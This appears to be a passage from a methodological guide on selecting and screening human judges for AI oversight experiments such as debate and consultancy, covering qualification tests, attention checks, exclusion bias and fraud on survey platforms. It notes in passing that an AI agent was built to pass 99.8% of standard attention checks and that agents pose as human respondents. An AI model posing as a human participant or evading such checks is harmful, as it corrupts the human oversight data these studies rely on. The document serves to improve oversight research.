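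Using experts can also make results harder to interpret. The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggested that participants' own knowledge can make a weak protocol look good, and experts have the most knowledge. Lay participants avoid much of this problem, and a team can afford hundreds of them.

The argument for recruiting experts is that professionals will approve the diagnoses and contracts, and lay people may not behave as they do. Even among radiologists, the least and most experienced reacted very differently to the same bad suggestions. Experts may also do better at settling disputes than at judging claims from scratch. When Huang and colleagues switched specialists to deciding between the existing verdict and an AI agent's challenge to it, accuracy on the hidden claims rose over four rounds to 90.9%. Some of the gain came from the agents, which became more capable from round to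 round.

People can also catch errors that models share. Arbel and Hoffman asked a follow-up question about the price in the bottle contract. Language models that had answered the main question correctly got the follow-up wrong in all 84 runs, and they chose the same wrong option in 81. Human readers did far better. A second model in place of the human overseer would not have caught that mistake.

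Experts are the right overseers when a study aims to draw conclusions about professional practice. They are usually a poor choice for the first test of a new protocol, because lay participants provide more data and clearer results. Once the model outperforms the experts, the answer key has to come from something more reliable than their opinion, such as a biopsy, a program's test suite, or a signed contract clause that the experimenters hid from participants.

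## Qualification tests and the selection of judges

Lay judges have no licence or degree to verify, so researchers can instead give applicants a qualification test that they must pass before entering the main study. A test can select for language, reasoning, diligence or skill at the task. The results then apply only to the kind of people who pass.

| What the team wants | Typical test | Who tends to drop out |
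|---|---|---|
| Language | Questions about a short passage | People reading in a second language |
| Reasoning | Numeracy or logic problems | People with little practice at formal problems |
| Diligence | A small paid job with a deadline | Careless people, but also busy ones |
| Task skill | Practice debates with known answers | People whom a persuasive wrong argument easily misleads |

How much it matters that a qualification test changes the sample depends on the target population. Employers would soon stop hiring a careless rater, so a test of diligence makes the sample more like working raters and less like the general public. Testing for task skill is riskier, because the people it removes may be the ones an oversight protocol would help most.

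Screening judges with a quiz about the subject can unintentionally change a study's result. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, debate's measured lead over consultancy was larger among judges with mainstream views than among sceptics. Admitting only people who passed a quiz on the disease would have excluded many of the sceptics and probably increased the measured lead.

### Agreement with the other judges

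Khan and colleagues began with 30 contractors, all fluent in English and vetted by the recruitment firm for general reasoning. They paid the contractors $35 an hour throughout, including the two weeks of training and testing.

In the training week, each contractor answered 24 easy questions about magazine articles, six under each of four protocols (debate and consultancy, with and without questions from the judge), and saw the right answer after each one. In the filtering week, contractors answered another 24 questions, split in the same way, but did not see the answers. These questions came from the difficult science fiction set used in the main experiments.

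The researchers then scored each contractor on agreement with the consensus and rated the quality of their written explanations as high, medium or low. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter on agreement and everyone whose explanations were rated low, which left 21 of the 30 contractors. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so the explanation ratings can have removed only one or two more.

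The researchers had the correct answers but chose not to use them to select judges. They wanted to know whether oversight works on hard questions that nobody can mark, and a team facing such questions could not select judges by accuracy. After the filtering, they checked the accuracy scores and found that accuracy and agreement ranked the contractors very similarly.

That check is weaker than it sounds, because both rankings came from the same 24 answers. When the majority is right on a two-option question, agreeing with it is the same as being right, so the two rankings can differ only because of questions the majority got wrong.

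Suppose the majority is right on a share c of the questions, and a judge is right with probability p on every question, whatever the majority thinks. The judge's expected agreement with the majority is

A = cp + (1 − c)(1 − p) = (1 − c) + (2c − 1)p.

If c, the share of two-option questions that the majority answers correctly, is 0.9, a judge who is 10 points more accurate than another will agree with the majority 8 points more often, so agreement is a good substitute for accuracy. If c is 0.6, the difference in agreement shrinks to 2 points, which is too small for a short test to detect. If c is below 0.5, better judges agree with the majority less often, and a filter based on agreement removes them.

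Selecting judges by how much they agree with others works well in some fields. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019) found that people whose decisions resembled other people's were more accurate at diagnosing breast and skin cancer, forecasting geopolitical events and answering general-knowledge questions. But this method may be less reliable for debates, because one persuasive false argument can mislead many judges in the same way. In one analysis, only 29% of participants were right about one of Liu and colleagues' four mysteries, so an agreement filter based on that story would have favoured the people who got it wrong.

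A filter that ranks judges by how often they agree with the majority can misrank them if the majority is wrong on even a few questions. If the majority is wrong on four of 24 questions, a judge who answers all 24 correctly agrees with it on only 20. The filter ranks that judge below one who always sides with the majority, even though the second judge answers only 20 correctly.

Selecting judges for their confidence can make decisions worse on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people's answers without letting them talk and took the answer of whoever was more confident. This usually improved decisions. But people were more confident in answers that most others shared, so when most people were wrong, the more confident answer was worse than that of the better individual.

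A team can protect itself by scoring accuracy on easy questions with known answers and using agreement only on hard questions. Khan and colleagues could have done this with their two weeks of data.

The training week also included a score meant to teach contractors to report honest probabilities. In its simplest form, such a score deducts (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the right answer. A judge who is truly 70% sure loses 0.21 on average by reporting 70%, and 0.27 by reporting 95%, the highest value the website allowed. Many contractors nevertheless thought the best strategy was always to report maximum confidence, so selecting judges by the score would have partly tested whether they understood it. The researchers removed the score and had everyone who passed the filter spend an hour or two on a calibration game.

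### Trial tasks and agreement with the researchers

Before their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues selected freelancers for reliability, not for getting the answers right. The freelancers completed a miniature version of the task, and a project manager or the lead researcher judged whether they had worked in a timely, committed and cooperative way.

Selecting freelancers for diligence and cooperation suited the experiment, which required 48 questions and about 16 hours of research from each of them. It also had little effect on the sample's accuracy, unless diligent people are better judges. But the assessment is subjective, so two managers may disagree about who was cooperative, and another team could not reproduce the selection exactly. A written rule, such as requiring delivery within three days with an explanation for every answer, would be easier to repeat.

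*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback, names two standard criteria for screening the people who rate model outputs. One is agreement with other raters, which Khan and colleagues used. The other is agreement with experts. OpenAI relied heavily on a version of the second when it hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four criteria:

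1. agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
2. agreement with the researchers' rankings of several model answers by quality
3. the quality of the applicant's own replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7
4. the applicant's own account of which topics and cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for

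The researchers aimed for scores of at least 75% on the two agreement measures and 6 out of 7 on the written replies, but used their judgment to make the final choice. They included the fourth criterion because they wanted a team that could recognise offence to many groups, and the law did not allow them to hire people by demographic traits.

A cutoff of 75% was demanding. In an earlier project on rating summaries, OpenAI researchers had agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The task was different, but the comparison suggests that some of them might have missed the cutoff if scored against their colleagues' answers.

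*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the screened group agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group from the same suppliers who took no screening test. Perhaps choosing people who were sensitive to different groups' concerns brought in more varied opinions, which could be an advantage for a team collecting preferences. Selecting people who agree with the researchers has a different drawback, since the model then learns from people who already share the researchers' taste.

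### What a 24-question test can tell apart

Suppose a team sets 24 two-option questions and admits everyone who gets at least 18 right. The chance that someone with true accuracy p will pass is

P(pass) = Σ C(24, k) pᵏ(1 − p)²⁴⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 18 to 24,

where C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. An applicant who is truly 80% accurate passes 81.1% of the time, and one who is truly 60% accurate passes 9.6% of the time. Someone who guesses every answer has a 1.1% chance.

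If half the applicants are strong judges, with a true accuracy of 80%, and half are weak judges, 45.4% of all applicants pass. Of those who pass, 0.811/(0.811 + 0.096), or 89.4%, are strong. About one in ten of the people admitted is therefore a weak judge who passed by luck, and the team turns away about one in five strong judges.

The next table keeps the pass mark at 75% and changes the length of the test.

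| Questions | Pass mark | 60% judges who pass | 80% judges who pass | Strong judges among those who pass | Average true accuracy of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 22.5% | 79.5% | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| 24 | 18 | 9.6% | 81.1% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| 48 | 36 | 2.2% | 85.2% | 97.5% | 79.5% |

Halving the test's length raises the share of weak judges among those admitted from 10.6% to 22.1%. Someone who only guesses has a 7.3% chance of passing the shorter test, so a team that attracts many guessers should avoid very short tests.

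Raising the pass mark is a cheaper way to get a higher share of strong judges, but it rejects more strong applicants. With 24 questions and a pass mark of 20, about 97% of those admitted are strong judges, but more than half of the strong applicants fail.

How well a test selects judges also depends on the mix of applicants. If only one applicant in five is a strong judge, 68% of those who pass the original 24-question test are strong, down from 89%. A test that worked well on contractors whom a firm had already vetted may therefore work less well on an open crowd platform.

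### Why scores fall after selection

People who pass a test usually do worse on the next one. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for an extreme score to score closer to the average when measured again. It happens because a score reflects both ability and luck, so people who pass tend to have more of both, but their luck does not carry over to the next test.

With the 24-question test, where half the applicants are of each kind, the averages are as follows.

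| Applicants | Score on the test | Expected score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Those who pass | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Those who fail | 59.8% | 63.5% |
| Everyone | 70.0% | 70.0% |

If a team put the people who failed the qualification test through a useless training course and then tested them again, their scores would improve by nearly 4 points even though nobody's ability had changed.

For this reason, a team should not reuse test scores as results. Suppose applicants take the test without help, and the main study then measures the accuracy of those who passed when they use an AI assistant that truly adds 5 points. They would score 82.9% with the assistant, compared with 82.3% on the test, so the assistant would seem to add less than a point. The team should measure the baseline on new questions after selection.

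The error goes the other way when researchers exclude people for scoring too high, as Bowman and colleagues did to keep their participants less knowledgeable than the model. Some of the remaining participants will have scored low through bad luck, so the group's unaided score is too low and the model's help looks more valuable than it is. The effect on that study was probably small, because each person answered 100 questions unaided, and luck moves a score on that many questions by only about 5 points.

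People selected for high scores do not always do noticeably worse later. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell discuss "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Their accuracy did not regress to the mean for years, so their original scores presumably owed little to luck. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble similar "superjudges" for debate, but noted that nobody knew whether a good filter existed.

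### Whether reasoning tests predict accurate judging

The 192 Prolific participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment took four reasoning tests after the main task. The numeracy test included questions such as what percentage of tickets win a car if the chance is 1 in 1,000. A syllogism test measured formal reasoning. The Cognitive Reflection Test 2 uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, it asks what place a runner is in after passing the person in second, and many people say first when the answer is second. The fourth test was a puzzle about moving blocks around a grid, which the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4.

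| Test | Correlation with accuracy on the main task |
|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 0.15 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test 2 | Not significant |
| Grid puzzle | Not significant |

Numeracy accounts for about 6% of the variance and syllogisms for about 2%, based on the squared correlations. Neither test predicted the main outcomes when the researchers added it to their regression models. Participants took the tests after about 47 minutes of instructions and questions, so tiredness or carelessness could have lowered both scores and produced some of the correlation.

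A team deciding whether to use such a test needs to know how many points of accuracy it would gain. For roughly normal scores, the gain is about

gain = r × i × SD,

where r is the correlation, SD is the standard deviation of accuracy and i depends on how many applicants the team keeps (0.80 for the top half). The interval that Recchia and colleagues give for average accuracy implies an SD of about 21 points. Keeping the better half on numeracy would therefore have raised accuracy by 0.25 × 0.80 × 21, or about 4 points. That would have brought participants from 71% to about 75%, the score they could have reached by accepting all of the model's answers.

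These results may understate how well a reasoning test can predict judging ability. Each participant judged only four questions, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 21 points in their scores. Little of the measured spread can have come from differences in skill, and even a perfect test of judging ability would have correlated only weakly with the scores. Validating a test requires many more judging questions per person.

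Each person in the second experiment answered 48 questions. Recchia and colleagues' statistical model separates differences between people from differences between questions, and the questions varied about three times as much as the people (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 in log-odds). On average, participants ended up giving the right answer a probability of about 77%. That probability would be 82% for a participant one standard deviation better than average, and 89% for a question one standard deviation easier than average.

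These freelancers had all passed a trial task and seen the same AI answers, which may have made them more alike. Still, even an excellent test could add only a few points in a group like this.

Native-level English did not significantly predict performance in the whole sample. It did among the 39 people in the second wave, where the estimated effect was enough to raise a 70% probability to 76%. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so it is weak grounds for excluding people without native-level English.

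It is also unknown whether the nine contractors Khan and colleagues filtered out would have done worse than those they kept, because the nine never judged in the main test.

Research on face recognition, where selection tests have a longer history, suggests that such tests bring modest gains. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* found that selecting people by their screening-test scores improved group accuracy somewhat on a realistic task, and that combining several people's answers improved it further. *Differences between and within individuals, and subprocesses of face cognition* found that performance on one face test predicted performance on another only modestly at best. A numeracy test has much less in common with judging a debate than two face tests have with each other.

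The safest choice is a test that resembles the main task, including its wrong answers. For the radiologists who read mammograms, experience mattered mainly when the supposed AI suggestions were wrong. On a 24-item test with six wrong suggestions, the expected scores of the most and least experienced groups would differ by about two items, and with 12 wrong suggestions by about 3.4. Teams should also score items with correct and wrong suggestions separately, since an applicant who rejects everything will score well on a test where most suggestions are wrong.

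### The best judges or ordinary ones

Selecting the best judges makes sense when a developer would do the same. A company that used debate to produce training data could test thousands of people and hire only the most accurate, so a study of ordinary judges would underestimate what the company could achieve. But if the overseer is an ordinary user of the system, such as a nurse or clerk who was not selected with a 24-question test, results from superjudges would overestimate how well that person could oversee it.

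Selecting judges can also hide the effect a study is meant to detect. Michael and colleagues' estimates implied that debate had a much smaller advantage with strong judges than with weak ones. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments and found that judges who were less confident at the start gained more from debate. They had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the general topic. An initial knowledge test would have removed many of these judges, and most of the errors that debate could correct would have gone with them.

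A majority vote of unscreened judges can be as accurate as a single judge selected by a test. In the example with equal numbers of 60% and 80% judges, a randomly chosen applicant is right 70% of the time. If three of them vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). One judge who passed the 24-question test is right 77.9% of the time, and a majority of three such judges would be right about 87% of the time.

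Selecting judges with a test requires fewer judgments than voting only in larger studies. To end up with 21 judges at a pass rate of 45.4%, a team must test about 47 people, whose 1,128 test answers it cannot use as results. Voting needs no test but adds two judgments to every question, so it requires fewer judgments overall if the team needs verdicts on fewer than 564 questions.

Carro and colleagues' results give some support to voting. Weighted votes raised their human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while single judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With about 100 people per experiment, the difference between the two final scores could be due to chance.

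When first trying a protocol, a team could give every applicant the qualification test, admit all who meet a basic standard of language and diligence, and compare the results of high and low scorers. Comparing them shows whether the protocol needs good judges, which a study of only the best judges can't show. This takes a larger sample, because each group has only half the judges. If the team excludes people based on the test, it should set the pass mark before seeing any scores, and report how many people applied and how many passed.

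## Attention and comprehension checks

Researchers use attention and comprehension checks during a study because a judge who passed an earlier qualification test may still skim a debate. A comprehension check tests whether a participant understood the instructions or the material. Every kind of check also fails some participants who were doing the task properly.

| Check | Whom it catches | Whom it may wrongly remove |
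|---|---|---|
| Instructed answer | People who respond without reading the item | People who miss one line, or whose software misbehaves |
| Trap question | People who say yes to everything, or lie to qualify | People who misclick, or confuse the false thing with a real one |
| Comprehension question | People who misunderstood the task | Attentive people with a poor memory or weaker English |
| Minimum reading time | People who click straight through | Fast readers |
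| Verdict compared with written reason | People who clicked the wrong answer | People who explain themselves badly |

An instructed-answer check tells participants which answer to select. For *HireWatch* (2026), a test of whether language models comply with US employment law, people on Prolific chose 25 interview questions from a list of 200. Two items were labeled as not being interview questions, with an instruction to include them anyway. Someone picking 25 items at random would include both about 1.5% of the time (25/200 × 24/199). But the second was at position 182, so an attentive person who had already found 25 good questions might never have reached it.

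Software glitches can also make attentive participants fail a check. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants had to set two sliders to −20 and 33. A few reported that the slider moved slightly after they submitted, so the researchers accepted answers within two points. The check still removed 66 of 493 people.

A trap question asks about something that cannot be true. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) asked people whether they used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist, and 6% said yes. When asked about the International Space Station, 10% claimed to have visited it. A third trap question asked about payments from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. This question is riskier because honest respondents could confuse that agency with the Railroad Retirement Board, a federal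 agency that pays pensions to railway workers.

Comprehension questions can cover the task or the material. Liu and colleagues asked participants what they were supposed to do (choose the side accusing the real culprit) and turned away anyone who answered incorrectly twice. Questions about the material also test memory. The slider study removed another 52 people who could not recall after the task how accurate the AI model was, and some of them may have read the figure carefully and then forgotten it.

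The pass mark matters less if people just below it behave like those just above it. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a method for having people evaluate images altered to fool AI systems, 12% to 14% of participants failed a check that required five correct answers out of six. The researchers later included seven people with four correct answers, and the results did not change significantly. Seven people are too few to be conclusive, but any team can easily repeat the comparison.

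Reading times need a sensible minimum. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) told participants to expect about 15 minutes, but the median was around 10, so a minimum of 15 minutes would have removed more than half of them. The slider study set its minimum at two standard deviations below the average time and removed nobody. This rule often can't remove anyone because a few very slow people inflate the standard deviation. If the average is 15 minutes and the standard deviation is 8, the minimum is minus one minute. A maximum reading speed in words per minute avoids both problems, though it can't detect someone who leaves the page open and looks at their phone.

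Participants' written reasons can reveal that they chose a verdict by accident. Recchia and colleagues found that in four of the 72 cases where participants corrected the model, the participant seemed to have given the opposite answer to the one they intended. Khan and colleagues attributed 4% of wrong verdicts in debates and 3% in consultancies to the same kind of accident. A team that looks for and corrects accidents only among the wrong verdicts will overstate accuracy. A confirmation screen that repeats the chosen answer would prevent many of these accidents.

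### How many failures to allow

Suppose a study has three checks and 80% of its participants are careful. Careful participants fail each check 5% of the time, and careless participants fail each check 50% of the time.

| Rule | Careful people removed | Careless people removed | Share of those removed who were careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove after one failure | 14.3% | 87.5% | 39% |
| Remove after two failures | 0.7% | 50.0% | 5% |
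| Remove after three failures | 0.01% | 12.5% | 0.4% |

The strictest rule catches most of the careless participants, but nearly two in five of the people it removes are careful. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had participants label posts about well-being. It used the middle rule, with three instructed answers in every 30 posts.

The share of people that a study removes depends as much on its rules as on its participants. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* recruited experienced fact-checkers from a prequalified group on Prolific and removed only 4 of 424 for failing attention checks. The slider study, also on Prolific, removed 120 of 493 (24%), including two who gave long runs of identical answers. The study of pluralistic values removed about 25%. Participants had to fail both attention checks to be excluded on that basis alone, but the study also screened for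 speed and for identical ratings throughout.

### Three screening methods on the same respondents

Mercer's study, which Pew Research Center published in August 2026, compared three ways of removing people who make no effort to answer truthfully. It used a survey of 11,114 American adults from an online opt-in marketplace, conducted just after the 2024 presidential election. Everyone completed the survey, including people who failed the checks, so Mercer could calculate what the results would have been under each method.

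The first method flagged anyone who said yes to any of four trap questions. The second was Sentry, CloudResearch's automated system that screens respondents before a survey with a few questions and a check of their device, location and browser. The third checked the name and address each respondent gave against a commercial file of registered voters and rejected anyone without a match.

Agreement bias is the tendency to say yes whatever the question. Mercer measured it as the share of people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon things. An order effect is the increase in the share of people who choose an answer when it is listed first rather than last.

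| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents flagged | None | 1,963 (18%) | 5,369 (48%) | 7,137 (64%) |
| Agreement bias | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average order effect, 13 questions | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Irrelevant, nonsensical or AI-written text answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Estimated lead of Harris over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

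Trap questions did about as well as prescreening while flagging far fewer people. Prescreening left slightly fewer bad text answers, but it excluded 3,406 more respondents. There is no direct way to tell how many of them were genuine.

Voter-file matching made the data worse because it removed mostly valid respondents. About half of the sample declined to give a name and address, and these people gave better data. Only 3% of them said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who gave their details. The figure was still 12% after matching, so the match itself seems to have caught few bad respondents. Some of them had evidently given details that matched a voter record, though possibly somebody else's.

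All three methods moved the vote estimate further from the actual result, a Trump win of about 2 points. Bad respondents, who disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump, had been offsetting an excess of Harris supporters among the genuine ones. People who said yes to 10 or more questions favoured Trump by 30 points. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, people with the same habit of saying yes favoured Biden by 34 to 51 points, so they may name whoever won.

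Excluding participants who fail attention or comprehension checks can improve individual answers but worsen the estimate if the remaining sample is skewed. This could happen in an oversight experiment if the careful participants also know more about the subject than the target population does.

The order effects apply most directly to judging. If an experiment puts the correct answer first half the time, a judge who always picks the first answer is right 50% of the time. Careless judging therefore pulls accuracy towards 50% under every protocol and makes real differences between protocols look smaller. Agreement bias matters more when judges must accept or reject a single answer, because a judge who says yes out of habit will accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong.

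### What oversight studies have done

Liu and colleagues combined several checks. Participants first answered a comprehension question. Each turn of the debate then opened with a countdown based on a reading speed of 600 words per minute, so participants had to spend at least 61 seconds on the shortest debate and 83 on the longest. After giving a verdict, they answered a question about what had happened in the story.

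The researchers excluded 31 people, two for failing the story question and 29 for reading faster than 400 words per minute, the top of the typical range for silent reading. On the shortest debate, that meant finishing in less than about 92 seconds. The story question was very easy. For the story about a missing briefcase, the correct option was that a briefcase went missing, which anyone who had read the opening turn would know.

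Liu and colleagues did not include the reading-speed limit, which accounts for nearly all of the exclusions, in the plan they registered before the study. The plan mentioned a comprehension check and an attention check without specifying either. They disclosed the change, but it's safer to fix such limits in advance, because researchers who have seen the results can choose the limit that gives the result they prefer.

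Recchia and colleagues set their exclusion limits in advance for their Prolific experiment. They excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or made more than three errors on the comprehension questions in the instructions. They enrolled replacements until they had 192 participants. Replacing participants restores the planned sample size, but it doesn't make the groups comparable again if the rule removed different kinds of people from each.

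The time limit could have affected the two main groups differently, because half of the participants had two extra arguments to read. For example, a hurried person might spend 110 seconds per question without the arguments and 130 seconds with them. If the measured time includes reading the arguments, the rule would remove this person from one group but not the other. A team that enrols replacements should therefore report how many people it removed from each group, because the final sample size does not show this.

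Recchia and colleagues also warned that commitment may have varied among participants despite the checks. Even carefully selected judges lose concentration. Inattention contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts that Khan and colleagues' contractors gave in debates, and to 11% of those they gave in consultancies.

Inattention contributed to 25% of judges' wrong verdicts in debates and 11% in consultancies, but this difference does not mean that judges paid less attention to debates. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, so inattention contributed to a wrong verdict in about 3% of all debates (0.25 × 12%) and 2.4% of all consultancies (0.11 × 22%). Perfect attention would have raised accuracy in debates from 88% to 91% at most. Stricter checks could therefore have improved these judges' accuracy only slightly, and checks at the start of the study would have missed lapses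 that came weeks later.

### How exclusions can create a false difference

Excluding people because of something they did after the treatment began can undo the benefits of random assignment, because the treatment may affect who fails a check.

Suppose an experiment compares debate with consultancy, and the two protocols work equally well. In both groups, 80% of judges are careful and answer correctly 75% of the time, while the other 20% are careless and answer correctly 50% of the time. Accuracy in each group is then 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%.

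After the verdict, the researchers ask the judges about a detail that the consultant repeated throughout but that came up only once in the longer debate. Every careless judge in the debate group fails, while those in the consultancy group all pass. The researchers exclude everyone who failed and find 75% accuracy in debate against 70% in consultancy. With 1,000 judges assigned to each group, this false gap would be about 2.4 standard errors, large enough to count as statistically significant.

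| Whom the check removes | Debate | Consultancy | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| All careless judges in both groups | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| All careless judges in debate only | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| 60% of careless judges in debate, 20% in consultancy | 72.7% | 70.8% | 1.9 points |
| All careless judges in debate, as many careful judges in consultancy | 75% | 68.75% | 6.25 points |

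The last row has the largest gap in the table, even though both groups lose 20% of their judges to exclusion. This could happen if a dishonest consultant never mentioned the event that the check is about, so that even careful judges failed.

*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) proves that dropping participants who fail a check taken after the treatment can bias the results, even when the failure rate is the same in every group. It identifies 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped participants this way.

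They also repeated a survey experiment on public support for a nuclear strike, this time without excluding anyone. Participants read that a nuclear weapon had a 90% chance of success and that a conventional one had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. The original researchers had excluded people who misjudged whether the nuclear advantage was nil, moderate or large, some of whom had mistaken the moderate advantage for a large one. After those exclusions, support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional weapon became less effective, but with everyone included, support was practically the same at 70% and 45%.

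Aronow and colleagues show how to calculate how much bias is possible. Suppose 10% of each group fails a check, those who pass are 75% accurate in both groups, and the researchers want to compare judges who would have passed under both protocols. At worst, one in nine of the people who passed in each group (0.1/0.9) would have failed under the other protocol, and nobody knows which ones. If all of these people were right, accuracy among the rest is (0.75 − 0.111)/0.889, or 71.9%. If all were wrong, it is 0.75/0.889, or 84.4%. Either protocol could therefore be up to 12.5 points better even when the two appear tied. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but the range widens quickly as more people fail.

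### Keeping the comparison fair

The best time to check attention is before assigning participants to groups, because the treatment cannot then affect who passes. In *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023) gave all participants the same short passage, usually about 140 words, asked factual questions about it, and then randomly assigned them to groups. In replications of several published experiments, participants who did well on these questions showed stronger treatment effects. The extra passage did not noticeably change the overall results. Passing was modestly related to age and race, so excluding participants who fail still changes the makeup of the sample.

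For an oversight experiment, the passage could be a short practice debate. Liu and colleagues already gave all participants the same practice debate, and a factual question about it would have measured their attention without any influence from the main debate.

An early check can't detect participants who lose interest later. Teams that need checks during the main task should use the same wording, timing and limits in every group. A check that tells participants which answer to select, unrelated to the debate, is better than a question about the debate's content, which some participants may have had less chance to learn. Identical checks reduce uneven failure rates between groups but don't eliminate them, because a longer or duller protocol may still make more people careless.

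The team should then report the results with and without exclusions. Including everyone avoids exclusion bias, but careless judges dilute the measured effect. If debate adds 10 points for careful judges and nothing for the careless 20%, the average gain in the full sample will be 8 points. Detecting that gain takes about 25% more recruits than a study that screens out every careless judge before assignment, even counting the fifth of recruits that study discards.

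Even without the excluded verdicts, a reader can calculate how much they could have changed the result. If Liu and colleagues kept to their planned allocation, they excluded 12 of the 160 people who saw biased rhetoric from the first speaker and 11 of the 160 who saw it from the second. Among those who remained, the rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 points. If the excluded people had split evenly, the effect would be about 8.0 points. If all of them had voted against the pattern, it would be 4.4 points, in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

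## Bots, impostors and participants who use chatbots

Attention checks can show that a participant is reading, but not who the participant is or where the answers come from. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*). A team that relies on such checks can miss four problems.

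| Threat | What it does to an oversight experiment |
|---|---|
| An AI agent completes the study by itself | Puts a model's judgment in place of a person's |
| One person uses several accounts | Counts the same judge many times |
| Someone lies to qualify, or passes the work on | Brings in people whom the team did not select |
| A real participant consults a chatbot | Supplies knowledge that the participant was meant to lack |

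A check that stops one of these often does nothing about the others. Verifying somebody's passport, for example, doesn't stop them from opening ChatGPT.

### Duplicate accounts, false identities and substitutes

Duplicate accounts make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose 200 accounts each answer one question, and one person controls 20 of them and gives the same answer every time. The effective sample size is 200²/(180 + 20²), or about 69. The same person could also see a question in the debate condition after learning its answer in the consultancy condition.

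For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025. On MTurk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. It is unlikely that so many people in a national sample had related addresses because they were on the same campus.

Some people buy access to worker accounts. According to the Association for Psychological Science, researchers found Facebook posts offering MTurk worker numbers for sale. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a similar market in accounts for AI training work, where the owner of an American or European account hires someone in another country to do the tasks and the two split the wage. An identity check at sign-up would not catch this arrangement, because the account owner is a real person.

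Many supposed bots turn out to be people of this kind. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues studied MTurk accounts with a history of poor data. They showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, called a "brinjal" in India. Of the problematic respondents, 96% gave the Indian names. The researchers then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and met real people, many of whom spoke little English. CloudResearch sells protection against such accounts, but anyone can easily repeat the vocabulary test.

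Specialist firms have also had trouble with spam and chatbot use. Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme, which helped train Google's AI systems, was supposed to be staffed by authorities in the relevant fields. Futurism reports, from internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., that contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish and reasoning written by GPT, and that Scale AI often paid for it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI's models because they used AI to do it. These cases don't show how common the problem is among vetted contractors, but they give teams a reason not to treat a firm's vetting as proof that contractors will do their own work.

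In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, one freelancer passed the work to someone else, which the study permitted. But the substitute may never have done the trial task that the researchers used to select freelancers, and any answers the freelancer gave about medical or legal experience may not have applied to the substitute.

One substitute could hardly have changed the result. Even if the substitute was 20 points less accurate than the freelancer, the average for a group of 53 would have fallen by only 0.4 points. But there may have been other substitutes, because the participants' screen recordings didn't show who was doing the work. A team that wants the people it selected to do the work themselves should forbid substitution in the contract and hold a short video call at the start and again partway through.

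Studies that don't require an account are the easiest to enter. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that a podiatry research team promoted through social media and professional groups in September 2025. The team expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334 responses, and the team suspected that AI had generated most of them.

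### Why estimates of AI use run from 1% to 84%

Four studies published in 2026 measured AI use on research platforms. Sehgal and colleagues matched donated ChatGPT histories to the donors' Prolific records. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon and colleagues looked for AI agents on ten platforms. Grace Zhang and colleagues, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave participants on seven platforms a set of tests for detecting AI. Xu and Malkin recorded copying and pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI.

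| Study | What counted as AI use | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT contributed to the submission | 712,930 submissions by 408 Prolific workers | 1% of submissions |
| Gordon and colleagues | Signs of an automated browser | 5,200 respondents | 11% to 16% on MTurk, 1% or less elsewhere |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five AI tests | 893 respondents | From 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk |
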